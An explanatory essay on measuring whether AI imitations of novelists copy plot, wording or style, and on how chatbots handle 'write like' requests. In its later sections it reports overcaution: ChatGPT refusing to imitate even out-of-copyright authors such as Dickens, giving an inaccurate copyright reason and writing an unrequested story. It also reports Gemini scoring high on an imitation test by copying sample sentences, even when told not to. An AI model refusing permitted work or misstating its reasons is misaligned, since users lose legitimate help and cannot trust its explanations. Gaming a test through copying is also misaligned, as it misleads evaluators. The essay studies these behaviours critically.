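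In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) offer a way to do something similar for plots. They found that stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 often repeat plot elements from other stories by the same models. Their Sui Generis score estimates how unlikely an element is to appear in other attempts at the story. They designed it to measure how varied AI stories are, but it could also help sort a borrowed plot into common and unusual parts. If someone asked a model for a hundred stories about a dishonest factory clerk, a suspicious foreman might appear in forty of them, while a chemist like Mr Dunmore would probably appear in none. Finding Mr Dunmore in a new story would therefore be much better evidence of copying than finding the foreman.

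This method could go badly wrong with a book that the model has memorized. Suppose *The Weighbridge* became so famous that Mr Dunmore turned up in thirty of the hundred stories. He would be scored as a cliché, even though he appeared so often only because the model kept copying him. Comparing against novels by people who couldn't have read *The Weighbridge* would avoid this, but it would be hard to collect enough of them on the same subject. Frequency also isn't quite the legal test, as Hand's ruling in the *Sheldon* case showed.

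*CopyJudge* (2025) follows the courts' procedure more directly, but for images. A model breaks each image into elements such as composition and colour pattern and removes the ones that copyright doesn't cover. Several models then debate how similar the remaining elements are, and another model makes the final decision. Scharrenberg and Sun's system for prose also checks for stock scenes. Both approaches rely on a language model to decide what is protected. For a novel, that means choosing a step on Hand's ladder, and debating doesn't give the models a rule for choosing one.

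### Copied text after an ordinary request

Most users who ask for an author's style aren't trying to extract a book, but they might still get some copied text by accident. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks and searched a 10-terabyte copy of the public web for text that matched the output. They counted only matches of at least 50 characters. The thirteen words in the ambassador text come to 56 characters, just long enough to count if somebody had posted them online.

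Depending on the model, such matches made up 7 to 15 percent of the output. The share was much lower in fiction than in factual writing. When the researchers used story ideas from a Reddit forum, half of the stories had no match. People who wrote stories from similar prompts copied even less than the models did. Very long matches were rare. About 2.5 percent of all outputs contained one of 100 characters, and 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. Asking for more creative writing reduced average copying but did not prevent occasional long passages.

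The models in that study are now old. The search covered the web rather than books, so it would have missed a sentence from a novel if nobody had quoted that sentence online. Many of the 50-character matches were also just common phrases.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o summaries of short excerpts from the 81 books mentioned above and had it write the scenes. They then looked for runs of five or more words in the output that also occurred anywhere in the same book, leaving out phrases that the summary had supplied. If 100 attempts at an excerpt each matched a different sentence, all of those sentences counted as covered. On average, the matches covered 7.36 percent of a book's words.

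That amount needs to be compared with the overlap that occurs by chance, which the researchers also measured. Between pairs of unrelated books, the matches covered 0.90 percent. Between a book and AI text about *other* books, they covered 11.10 percent, which is higher than the result for GPT-4o. The large quantity of AI text explains much of the difference between the two controls. With 100 attempts at every excerpt, a phrase like "at the end of the" will eventually appear.

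The second control is an imperfect match for the GPT-4o test because its text came from fine-tuned models, which may write more like novelists. A better control would have compared GPT-4o's ordinary output with unrelated books. Even so, the 7.36 percent is not evidence of copying beyond what chance could produce.

The longest run of matching text in any of GPT-4o's outputs was 26 words. When measuring this, the researchers did not exclude phrases taken from the summary, so some of those words may have come from the prompt. If none did, a run of that length could matter in Europe, where the Munich court protected fifteen words of a song, but it would be unlikely to decide a case in New York. Fine-tuning a model on an author's books, however, can make it reproduce long passages verbatim.

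The GPT-4o scenes may still infringe despite their low verbatim overlap with the originals. Liu and colleagues print a few of them beside the originals. In the scene from Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, the model keeps the two retired actresses downstairs, their terriers Hamish, Andrew and Jock, the man upstairs with his mouse circus, and the neighbours' habit of calling the heroine Caroline. It replaces Gaiman's plain sentences with figurative ones, describing a house that "wears its history like a cloak". The incidents came from the summary in the prompt, so CopyBench, which tests what a model remembers, would ignore the names. A court comparing the two texts would count them regardless of who supplied them.

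When a user asks a model to write about their own divorce in Ashdown's style, the request contains none of her plot. If a dishonest clerk and a chemist interested in sugar yields appeared in the answer, the model would have supplied them itself. Neither experiment tested a request like that. A sensible test would check the answer against CopyBench's lists of events and names, leave the opening scene out of the prompt, and use the same request with another author's name as a control.

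## How can similarity of style be measured, and what does a high score show?

Whether a story reads like Ashdown's work is a separate question from whether it uses her plot and characters. Researchers have mostly measured similarity of style with stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which counts things like common words and sentence lengths. More recently, some have asked a language model to judge how alike two texts are. With either method, a text can score high because it imitates well or because it copies.

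### Burrows's Delta

The best-known stylometric measure is Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002 to help identify who wrote disputed texts. It counts common words, such as "the", "and" and "had", and leaves out distinctive ones. Every writer uses common words constantly, whatever the subject, and hardly anybody notices how often. Someone imitating Ashdown will remember to name the day of the week, but probably doesn't know how often she writes "and".

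The calculation starts with how often each common word occurs per 1,000 words of a text. It then turns each frequency into a z-score,

z = (f − μ) / σ,

where f is the word's frequency in the text, μ is its average frequency across a collection of comparison texts, and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency usually varies from text to text. A z-score of +2 means that the text uses the word far more than usual. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts, A and B, over n words:

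Δ = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n.

The smaller the Delta, the more alike the texts are.

Researchers normally use hundreds of words, but this table uses three, with invented frequencies, to show the arithmetic. The imitation is a long story that a model wrote in Ashdown's style, and the last column covers the stories the model writes when nobody names an author.

| Word | Average (standard deviation) | *The Weighbridge* | *Early Closing* | Imitation | Model's ordinary stories |
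|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 55 (5) | 65, z = +2.0 | 63, z = +1.6 | 60, z = +1.0 | 57, z = +0.4 |
| and | 30 (5) | 20, z = −2.0 | 22, z = −1.6 | 25, z = −1.0 | 28, z = −0.4 |
| had | 10 (2) | 14, z = +2.0 | 13, z = +1.5 | 9, z = −0.5 | 8, z = −1.0 |

Delta between *The Weighbridge* and the imitation is (1.0 + 1.0 + 2.5) / 3 = 1.5. The raw frequencies differ by 5 for all three words, but "had" counts most because novelists vary least in how often they use it. Delta between Ashdown's two books is much lower, at (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.43.

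The model's ordinary stories are 2.07 from *The Weighbridge*, so asking for Ashdown's style did bring the model closer to her. But the imitation is only 0.57 from those ordinary stories, so a program choosing between Ashdown and the model would pick the model. Whether an imitation passes as Ashdown's depends partly on who else is on the list. If the only other candidate were a novelist who writes nothing like her, the program might well pick Ashdown.

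Delta also needs long texts. The swimming-baths text has only 40 words, and two of them are "had". That is a rate of 50 per 1,000, which gives an absurd z-score of +20. Even with a whole novel, Delta would miss most of what a reader recognises in Ashdown, such as a late joke or a drab workplace, because it only counts common words like "the".

### Do imitations pass as the author's work?

In *Beyond the surface* (*Digital Scholarship in the Humanities*, 2025), George Mikros applied a variant of Delta that compares the 1,000 most frequent words by cosine to imitations of Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley. GPT-4o wrote 45 stories on nine themes found in both *The Old Man and the Sea* and *Frankenstein*. It wrote nine of the stories in its usual style and the other 36 in imitation of Hemingway or Shelley, given either the author's name alone or a 15,000-word excerpt.

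The imitations formed groups of their own, apart from both novels. *Frankenstein* averages 41.5 words per sentence, while GPT-4o's ordinary stories averaged 15.0. With Shelley's name in the prompt, the average rose to 17.7, and with the excerpt, to 19.8. The Hemingway imitations were closer, at about 13 words against his 14.2, but GPT-4o wrote short sentences anyway. Hemingway repeats his words a great deal, but naming him made GPT-4o's vocabulary more varied than usual. The excerpt helped only slightly.

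Mikros also trained programs to sort the texts under seven labels, one each for Hemingway and Shelley and five for the different kinds of GPT-4o story. The programs were right 80 to 84 percent of the time and almost always recognised the real Hemingway and Shelley. So a program trained on examples of the imitations can usually tell them from the originals. A program that could choose only among human authors might still attribute an imitation of Hemingway to Hemingway. Each author was represented by a single book, so the programs may have learned to recognise *Frankenstein* rather than Shelley's style.

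*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) uses two methods to test models' imitations of everyday writers. Authorship attribution picks the most likely writer from a list, while authorship verification checks whether two texts have the same author. The paper concludes that models still struggle to reproduce habits that these writers never state explicitly.

Verification is the harder test, and forensic linguists rely on it when somebody disputes who wrote a message. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, gave GPT-4o samples of real people's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite someone else's text to match. They tested four kinds of prompt against six verification methods. The methods rejected the imitations, and some did so more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, so a stranger's message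 could look more like the target's writing than GPT-4o's imitation did. Part of the reason was that GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied.

Zeng and Nini also describe a human imitator who made a subtler mistake. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists spotted that he put them in different grammatical positions than she did.

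In *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, O'Sullivan compared machine and human writing in general and found that GPT-3.5 and Llama texts rarely resembled human ones. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, summarises the result as tight clusters of machine text beside much more scattered human writing. Alsadhan then had three models from 2024 imitate the poems of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and the tweets of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A classifier using only eight features could tell the imitations from the originals. The most useful feature was perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word. These imitations were too regular, whereas the machine writing in Zeng and Nini's messages was too varied, so there may be no single feature that identifies machine writing in every kind of text.

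These results don't necessarily contradict the experiment in which readers preferred fine-tuned imitations to human ones. Mikros, Alsadhan, and Zeng and Nini all tested prompted models, and prompting didn't impress readers in that experiment either. Zeng and Nini deliberately left out fine-tuning. Readers also respond to different things from those that word counts measure, so somebody who loves Ashdown's jokes could love an imitation that uses "had" half as often as she does.

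### The best imitator was copying

The models in those studies are old. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six models available in January 2026 could imitate Amazon reviewers rather than novelists. They picked 100 people whose reviews were unusually consistent in style. A model read three reviews by one person, then wrote a review of a different kind of product, imitating that person's style.

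The researchers scored the imitations using embeddings from a program trained to place texts by the same writer close together. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation passed if it was within 0.265 of the target's reviews. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations passed 32.5 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5's 2.5 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast's 1.5 percent. No imitations by GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro or DeepSeek 3.2 passed.

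Gemini achieved this result partly by copying from the sample reviews. Gupta and Ishihara searched the imitations for sentences from those samples and found 743 exact matches in Gemini's first 200 reviews, nearly four per review. When a second prompt told it not to copy, the number fell only to 690. Claude Opus had 11 matches with the first prompt and 17 with the second. Some repetition is normal, since reviewers reuse their own phrases, but comparing one half of each person's reviews with the other half turned up only 58 matches. Gemini also copied sentences with small substitutions, such as changing "fitbit" to "the developers" in "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part".

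Copying an author's sentences raises a style score because those sentences are the closest match to the author's style. If a model writes a divorce story that includes three sentences from *The Weighbridge*, those sentences could make the story score higher for style than the swimming-baths text, but they also make it legally riskier. Anyone who reports a style score should therefore also report the verbatim overlap. Deleting the copied sentences before scoring would be even better.

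The researchers also found that reviewers with a consistent style were easier to imitate, most clearly for Gemini, where the correlation was 0.66. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Ashdown, who does the same few things in every book, might therefore be an easy target. But some of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because if a person's reviews are far apart in style, no new text can be close to all of them, however good the imitation.

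The writing of all six models also had recognisable patterns. A classifier correctly identified a review's source, either a human or one of the models, about 87 percent of the time. Its most useful clues included contractions like "I've" and "don't". Several of these appear twice in the published list, probably because some reviews used straight apostrophes and others curly ones. If so, part of what the classifier learned was typography, which few people would call style.

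### PSALM's ten evaluators

A model judge is a language model that scores other texts against written instructions. It can score features that are hard to count, such as whether two narrators keep the same distance from their characters. Scharrenberg and Sun cite research in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters on the quality of chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time. In another study they cite, GPT models were only moderately reliable at finding faults in legal arguments, and did better when the instructions defined the legal terms.

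PSALM (Probing Stylistic Appropriation by Language Models) is the most detailed attempt so far to turn copyright rules into instructions for a model judge. Six of its ten evaluators measure similarity, and the other four check for reasons the similarity might be lawful. Each evaluator breaks its topic into five or six narrower questions and gives them different weights.

| Evaluator | Questions with most weight | Question with least weight |
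|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Vocabulary, sentence structure | Tone |
| Narrative voice | Point of view, distance from the characters | How the narrator addresses the reader |
| Character | Traits, development, relationships | Role in the story, such as mentor |
| Plot structure | Order and causes of events, overall design | General plot functions |
| Scene sequence | What happens in each scene and how it unfolds | Type of scene |
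| World-building | Geography, the world's rules | Its general logic |
| Parody and satire | Recalling the source, differing from it | Fair balance |
| Pastiche | Recalling the source's style, skill of imitation | Differences in content, proportionality |
| Quotation | Presence of quotations, legitimate purpose | Fair balance, prior publication |
| Stock elements | Genre conventions, stock characters | Common themes, technical necessities |

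The content evaluators follow Hand's ladder of abstraction fairly closely. They give little weight to a mentor or a climactic confrontation, which anyone may use, and much more to a character's particular history or a specific chain of events. Although Scharrenberg and Sun designed PSALM for EU law, they drew much of their guidance on plots and stock elements from *Nichols* and other American cases.

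In the writing-style evaluator, a judge receives both texts and answers six questions separately, each time choosing one of five descriptions that range from "clearly different" to "near-identical". The judge then receives its six answers and their weights, and chooses an overall verdict worth 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

The table below shows how this might work for the swimming-baths text and the opening of *The Weighbridge*, using invented answers. The last column converts the answers to numbers to show the weighting. The weights fall within PSALM's ranges.

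| Question | Weight | Possible answer | As a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 25% | Short, everyday words in both | 0.8 |
| Sentence structure | 25% | One brief statement after another in both | 1.0 |
| Rhythm | 15% | Many full stops, with a longer sentence now and then | 0.8 |
| Rhetorical patterns | 15% | No questions or commands, little repetition | 0.8 |
| Organisation | 15% | A single paragraph with few linking words | 0.8 |
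| Tone | 5% | Dry and detached in both | 1.0 |

The weighted average is 0.86, and the nearest verdict is 0.8, "very similar". In PSALM, the judge is prompted to take the weights into account, then picks a verdict and writes a justification without this average being calculated, so nobody can be sure how closely it followed the weights. The officialese text, with its "customary way of expressing gratitude", would get 0 or perhaps 0.3.

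The gaps between verdicts are also a little odd. Scharrenberg and Sun say they made moves into or out of the extreme categories count for more than moves in the middle. That's true at the bottom of the scale, where the first step is worth 0.3. But at the top, moving from "very similar" to "near-identical" adds only 0.2, less than the 0.3 for moving from "moderately similar" to "very similar". They acknowledge that the spacing is a rule of thumb.

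### Fifty pairs of texts

To check the judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, the researchers wrote 50 pairs of texts, five for each evaluator. Each pair illustrated one of the five verdicts. For example, in the pair for the top verdict on writing style, the second text was nearly identical to the first. The judge scored every pair five times. Of the 250 scores, 211 were within 0.1 of the intended score and another 26 were within 0.2. The average error was 0.037.

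The judge accurately scored pairs that were completely different or almost the same. All 13 of the larger errors were on pairs in between, and in most of them the judge confused neighbouring verdicts. The evaluators for pastiche and character, which are also two of the hardest questions for a court, were the least reliable. On each, a pair that should have scored 0.8 averaged 0.64.

The test shows that GPT-5-nano can follow the instructions, but not that the instructions are right, because the same people wrote the instructions and the pairs and decided the correct answers. No copyright lawyer scored the texts, and none of the texts came from a real dispute. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge these limits. The test also used only one pair for each level of each evaluator. Scoring the same pastiche five times shows whether the judge is consistent about that pastiche, but very little about how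 it would score others.

### Old Dutch books and a small model

The main experiment used works by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, all out of copyright. Language models translated passages into English and modern Dutch, and a model wrote a request for each passage that described its scene and asked for it in the style of the work or author. The researchers used the resulting pairs of requests and passages, around 500 in total, to fine-tune separate English and modern Dutch versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small Meta model.

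The researchers then tried to make the models unlearn roughly 130 of the passages while retaining the rest. Unlearning here meant further training that made the models less likely to produce the chosen passages. The table gives average scores for the passages chosen for unlearning. "Word overlap" combines exact matching with ROUGE-L and a similar score.

| Type of score | Before fine-tuning (English / Dutch) | After fine-tuning (English / Dutch) | After unlearning (range for both languages) |
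|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Style and narrative voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| Character, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| Possible exceptions | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.28 |

The scores after fine-tuning don't support Scharrenberg and Sun's conclusion that fine-tuning made the models appropriate style well beyond verbatim memorisation. Word overlap was nearly perfect because the models were reciting the passages. Even for the Dutch passages later marked for forgetting, about 90 percent of the answers contained the whole passage word for word. A copied page has the same style, plot and characters as the original, so the style score of 1.00 adds almost no information beyond the overlap score. Gemini's success with the Amazon reviews similarly owed a lot to copying.

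The scores after unlearning are more interesting because most of the copying had stopped by then. Style scores remained above their starting point, by roughly 0.1 in English and more in Dutch. The models may have kept some of the authors' style after they stopped reproducing most of the wording. But for some authors, the researchers unlearned only certain books and still trained the models on others, so it would be surprising if none of their style remained. The scores may also partly reflect the style of the language model that translated most of the passages, since any habits it had would appear in all of its translations.

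The comparison with the original models also has problems. The paper says that unlearning didn't return the models to their starting point, and tests this on the passages they were meant to keep. For English plots, it gives the original model's score as 0.98, but that is the fine-tuned model's score. The original English model averaged only 0.27 on those passages across all types of content. The paper also says in one place that the original models received more general prompts than the later versions, and in another that the prompts were identical. More general prompts alone would have lowered the original models' scores.

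A better test of style would ask a fine-tuned model to write about subjects that the imitated author never covered, and would discard any answer with copied sentences. Scharrenberg and Sun did find that unlearning eliminated exact copies of the passages the models were meant to forget, but some answers still scored as very similar or near-identical for characters or world-building.

### A high style score and a low one

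PSALM counts writing style as one of six signs of infringement. Many lawyers would reject that. Judge Chhabria ruled that style isn't copyrightable, and even Buccafusco would count a copied style only if the content matched too. Scharrenberg and Sun reason that style consists of the free and creative choices that EU law protects. However, the Munich ruling on song lyrics protected particular words, not their authors' style.

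The weights are another difficulty because the researchers chose them by judgement rather than from decided cases, and no court has approved them. The researchers also point out that a strong score on one question can make up for a weak score on another, while in law a missing element may end the case. For example, if a text takes nothing original from Ashdown, her claim fails even if the average score is high.

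Someone who looked only at style scores could worry about the wrong text. If they ran the invented texts through PSALM, the swimming-baths text might get 0.8 for writing style, as in the table above, and 0 for character and plot. It's a pastiche in the everyday sense, and almost certainly lawful. The chemist text might get 0 for style because of its exclamation mark and its "loving him, loathing him". But against an outline of the whole novel, it could get 0.8 for both character and plot, because it has Connie, her brother, the false weights and Mr Dunmore's demand. It's the one that could infringe if the story went on.

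Even the high plot score depends on which passages the judge is given, because the experiment compared one passage with another. Mr Dunmore doesn't appear in the opening of *The Weighbridge*, so a comparison with that page alone would miss him. The researchers admit that their method can't yet detect similarities spread across a whole book.

The pastiche evaluator is supposed to correct for harmless imitation, but the closer a text comes to Ashdown's sentence rhythm and vocabulary, the higher it scores for both pastiche and infringement. PSALM has no rule for weighing the two scores against each other. The evaluator also follows Advocate General Emiliou's opinion rather than the Court of Justice's later ruling. It scores a text higher for skill and respectful tribute and lower for mockery, although the Court accepts humorous or critical dialogue with a work as pastiche. The Kraftwerk sample,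 which is a lawful pastiche but not a stylistic imitation, would probably have scored poorly.

A developer could still use the style score to check whether a model had done what the user asked. If the user asked for a divorce story in Ashdown's manner, a style score of 0.8 would be a success. Any long run of Ashdown's own words would be worth investigating, and so would a high score for plot or character, since the user never asked for Connie or Mr Dunmore.

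## What do AI companies let their models do?

In July 2026, ChatGPT started declining requests to imitate authors' styles. OpenAI had not said in anything it published that ChatGPT would refuse, so users found out for themselves. Other companies' chatbots were still imitating authors on request. A chatbot's behaviour can therefore be quite different from its company's written rules.

### OpenAI's sentence about creators

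OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec, and trains them to follow it. Each rule has a level of authority. Users can override rules at the lowest level without realizing it. For example, asking for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Root rules have the highest level, and neither users nor the developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can switch them off.

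OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) includes "Respect creators and their rights" as a root rule. The heading dates from the first version in May 2024, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* outlines. Under the one-sentence rule, the model has to respect creators, including their intellectual property, but should still try to help users. In the two examples given, the model should decline to provide the lyrics of a song still in copyright and offer to discuss its themes, and should decline to help a user get round a newspaper's paywall.

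Both examples are about obtaining a particular text, so they don't help with a divorce story in Ashdown's style, which copies none of her text. One reader could take "respect creators" as a ban on imitating them, and another could answer that copyright gives Ashdown no right in her style for the model to respect. The Next Web reports that the December 2025 version had no written rule about imitating a writer's style either.

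The October document allows more paraphrase than one might expect. OpenAI puts the rule on creators under "restricted content", along with dangerous information and private data, and makes an exception to that category for text the user supplies. The model should comply with limited requests to translate, summarise or paraphrase such text, and should assume the user has the right to provide it, but it shouldn't invent missing parts. If a user pasted in the opening of *The Weighbridge* and asked for it in officialese, the model should therefore produce something like the officialese text, but it shouldn't supply the next page if asked.

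OpenAI's reason is that someone who already has the material can do little extra harm with a transformed copy. That makes sense for one of its examples, turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet, but less sense for a novel, because rewritten copies can harm the novelist. OpenAI leaves that problem to its terms of use, which forbid violating other people's rights, and says it may also block requests or monitor for unusual activity. Under the written rules, then, ChatGPT should produce one of the two riskiest of our four texts on request, and no rule mentions the safest one.

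### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to care about creators' rights and not help infringe them, but also to recognise that most uses of existing works, such as analysis, short quotation and parody, can be legitimate. This is a little more informative than OpenAI's sentence because it names some permitted uses. Claude must still judge whether imitating Ashdown without parody is legitimate.

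Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the instructions that its app adds to the start of every conversation. Several from 2025 had Claude avoid creative writing about real, named public figures and persuasive text that attributes invented quotations to them. Those instructions protect a person's name rather than a style. They would discourage a made-up interview with Ashdown, but not a story about swimming baths.

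Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids infringing intellectual property and impersonating anyone, living or dead, without disclosure and in order to deceive. The impersonation rule would bar a user from posting the swimming-baths text as a lost piece by Ashdown, but not from posting it as an imitation. The rule puts the responsibility on the user, who knows what the text is for, and gives Gemini no reason to refuse the request.

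Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, as long as they kept its filters on and weren't trying to infringe. The promise doesn't set rules for imitation, but it means Microsoft could have to pay if Copilot's imitations include too much of somebody's novel.

### The rule for living artists

Image models had a rule about style well before chatbots did. OpenAI designed DALL·E 3, the image generator it released in 2023, to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

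In practice, the rule was broader than that. Users soon got ChatGPT to reveal the instructions it followed when writing prompts for DALL·E 3. They ruled out the style of any artist whose latest work was from after 1912, and gave Pablo Picasso and Frida Kahlo, both long dead, as examples. If a user named such an artist, ChatGPT had to replace the name with three adjectives for the style, then add a movement or era and a medium. Applied to prose, this would turn "like Marit Ashdown" into something like "flat, dry, exact; English social comedy; short fiction". The result might broadly resemble Ashdown's work, but the description would leave out her weekdays and her late jokes.

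When OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, it kept its rule against imitating individual living artists but allowed the styles of whole studios. Users then made the many Studio Ghibli-style pictures that Authors Alliance wrote about. Hayao Miyazaki, whose drawing largely defines that style, was alive at the time. The rule would cover a request that named him but not one that named his studio, even if both produced the same picture.

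### Thirty-five answers from five chatbots

On 15 July 2026 the research outlet No Latency published an audit of how five chatbots handled requests to write like named authors. The table combines two summaries of the audit, one by The Next Web and one in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026).

| Chatbot | Living authors | Dead authors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Declined and offered an alternative | Imitated, even if recently dead |
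| Perplexity | Declined and offered an alternative | Declined |
| Claude | Imitated, with a caveat | Imitated, with a caveat |
| Copilot | Imitated, with a caveat | Imitated, with a caveat |
| Gemini | Imitated | Imitated |

The right-hand column relies on Keverenge, who mentions no difference between living and dead authors for the last three chatbots. Claude wrote an essay in Laura Beers's style when she asked for one, which fits its entry.

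The audit covered only 35 responses. If No Latency divided them equally, each chatbot gave seven answers, perhaps four of them about living authors. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a sample this small can easily miss an occasional refusal. A chatbot that declined a quarter of all requests at random would still comply four times in a row about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32). Chance is a less likely explanation for the split in ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT had declined at random half the time, the probability of a perfect division between living and dead authors over seven answers would have been less than 1 percent (0.5⁷ = 0.008).

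The Next Web attributes the differences to the companies' policies, since all five models can do the task. That is probably right about ChatGPT and Perplexity. The caveats from Claude and Copilot are more ambiguous, because a model can learn to add disclaimers without anyone writing a rule about authors.

A chatbot's willingness to imitate an author is also separate from its skill at it. In Gupta and Ishihara's test with Amazon reviewers, Gemini was by far the best imitator, but partly because it copied sentences from the samples. If it did the same with novelists, the chatbot that gives users the fewest warnings would also be the one whose output most needed them.

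### What changed in late July

On 27 July the technology site Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT was now declining to closely imitate dead authors as well as living ones. Its journalists had asked for stories in the style of Stephen King, J.K. Rowling, Amy Tan, Ernest Hemingway and Charles Dickens. Each time, ChatGPT declined to imitate the author closely and offered an original text with some of the author's broad qualities.

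Other outlets then ran their own tests. Spider's Web's *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza* (2026) describes refusals in Poland to imitate Andrzej Sapkowski, the living author of the *Witcher* books, and the poet Czesław Miłosz, who died in 2004. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* also reports a refusal for Agatha Christie. According to Hajdari, ChatGPT refused Fast Company's request for John Steinbeck's style but then wrote an unrequested 750-word Depression-era story instead.

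Some of these answers were only partial refusals. When Keverenge asked for the opening of the *Odyssey* rewritten in King's style, ChatGPT declined to copy King's phrasing but supplied a version that it said captured "the hallmarks of his style", including conversational narration and creeping dread. A user who skipped the disclaimer might think they had got what they asked for. Engadget had the same impression of its Christie story, and thought the response was closer to a disclaimer than an outright refusal.

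The journalist at Spider's Web found that ChatGPT's substitutes, prose and poetry "in a kindred spirit", were far from how Sapkowski and Miłosz write. Hajdari reports that early results often read flatter than the originals, with short paragraphs and little force. But models working from a prompt were already poor imitators in most of the experiments described earlier, so flat prose doesn't show that ChatGPT was limiting its imitation. Testing that would require comparing the new stories with ones ChatGPT wrote in the same authors' styles before the change.

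### Dickens no, Shakespeare yes

ChatGPT declined Engadget's request to imitate Christie, saying her works are "still under copyright". Based on that reply, The Next Web suggests that OpenAI had moved the line from living authors to all authors whose works are still in copyright. The table compares the press tests with that theory.

| Author | Died | Still in US copyright in July 2026? | ChatGPT's response |
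|---|---|---|---|
| King, Rowling, Tan, Sapkowski | Living | Yes | Declined |
| Czesław Miłosz | 2004 | Yes | Declined |
| Agatha Christie | 1976 | Books from after 1930 | Declined |
| John Steinbeck | 1968 | Books from after 1930 | Declined |
| Ernest Hemingway | 1961 | Books from after 1930 | Declined |
| Charles Dickens | 1870 | No | Declined |
| William Shakespeare | 1616 | No | Imitated |
| Christopher Marlowe | 1593 | No | Imitated |

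Copyright doesn't explain why Ars Technica got a refusal for Dickens, since his copyrights expired everywhere long ago. A ban on all named authors doesn't explain it either, because it would also have blocked Shakespeare and Marlowe, and Keverenge had no trouble with them. The old cut-off for images would have allowed Dickens, who predates it by more than forty years.

The reason ChatGPT gave for refusing the Christie request is weak evidence of why it refused. A chatbot generates an explanation of its refusal the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may have little to do with the actual cause. ChatGPT's explanation was also partly wrong, because Americans may freely copy the novels Christie published through 1930, including the first ones about Hercule Poirot and Miss Marple.

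ChatGPT may not follow a precise rule. OpenAI could have trained it to be generally cautious about authors, with the caution showing more strongly for some names than others. The requests also differed, since Keverenge wanted a rewritten passage from Homer and the others mostly wanted new stories. Each outlet tried only a few prompts, which is too few to distinguish a rule from chance.

A better test would give ChatGPT the same request twenty times for each of a dozen authors whose dates of death range from Marlowe's time to the present. It should also include an invented author, such as Marit Ashdown. If ChatGPT refused to write like Ashdown, copyright could not be the reason, because there are no books to protect, and the words "in the style of" would have been enough to trigger the refusal.

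The date of the change is also uncertain. The Next Web says the line moved in two weeks, but that is the time between the audit's publication and Ars Technica's report, and No Latency must have run its tests before publication. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that it began introducing a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in ChatGPT on 9 July. If No Latency tested the old model and Ars Technica the new one, the change may have come with the new model, without a separate decision by OpenAI in the second half of July.

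All the press tests used ChatGPT, so they don't show how the same models behave in other companies' writing apps. OpenAI can give ChatGPT instructions that users never see. If the new caution came from such an instruction, a novelist using an app built on OpenAI's models might not have noticed any change. If it came from training or from a root rule, the app's developer could not have removed it.

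### OpenAI's silence

OpenAI did not respond when Ars Technica asked for comment, although it has made a point of publishing its reasons for refusing requests. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the section on limits as "fully covering all the reasons" its models should refuse a request. In the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI promises further transparency when it significantly changes its models' behaviour.

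The Model Spec also warns that its public text may omit details and that released models don't yet follow it fully. The July refusals could come from a broad application of the sentence about creators, an unpublished detail, or an unintended side effect of training. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August, three weeks after the press reports. Its summary lists changes on teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do, along with "a few other small changes". None of the changes it names concerns authors' style.

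OpenAI has not explained the change, which journalists have mostly attributed to worry about authors' lawsuits. *Ya no se puede jugar a imitar a autores con ChatGPT* (2026), an article in the Spanish magazine Jot Down, calls it a matter of legal survival rather than conscience. Hajdari suggests that the change lets OpenAI argue that ChatGPT inspires rather than reproduces. These explanations are inferences, but some evidence supports them. The Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and The Next Web quotes a complaint about ChatGPT's "uncanny ability to generate text similar to" copyrighted work.

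Fear of being sued may well have influenced OpenAI, but it doesn't predict which companies' models refuse to imitate authors. Authors had been suing OpenAI since 2023, and ChatGPT kept imitating dead writers for most of that time. Spider's Web suggests that OpenAI wanted to avoid Anthropic's expensive mistake, but Anthropic's settlement was over pirated books, and refusing to imitate Hemingway does nothing about piracy. Claude was also still imitating authors in No Latency's audit, and so was Gemini, which didn't even add a caveat, although publishers are suing Google too.

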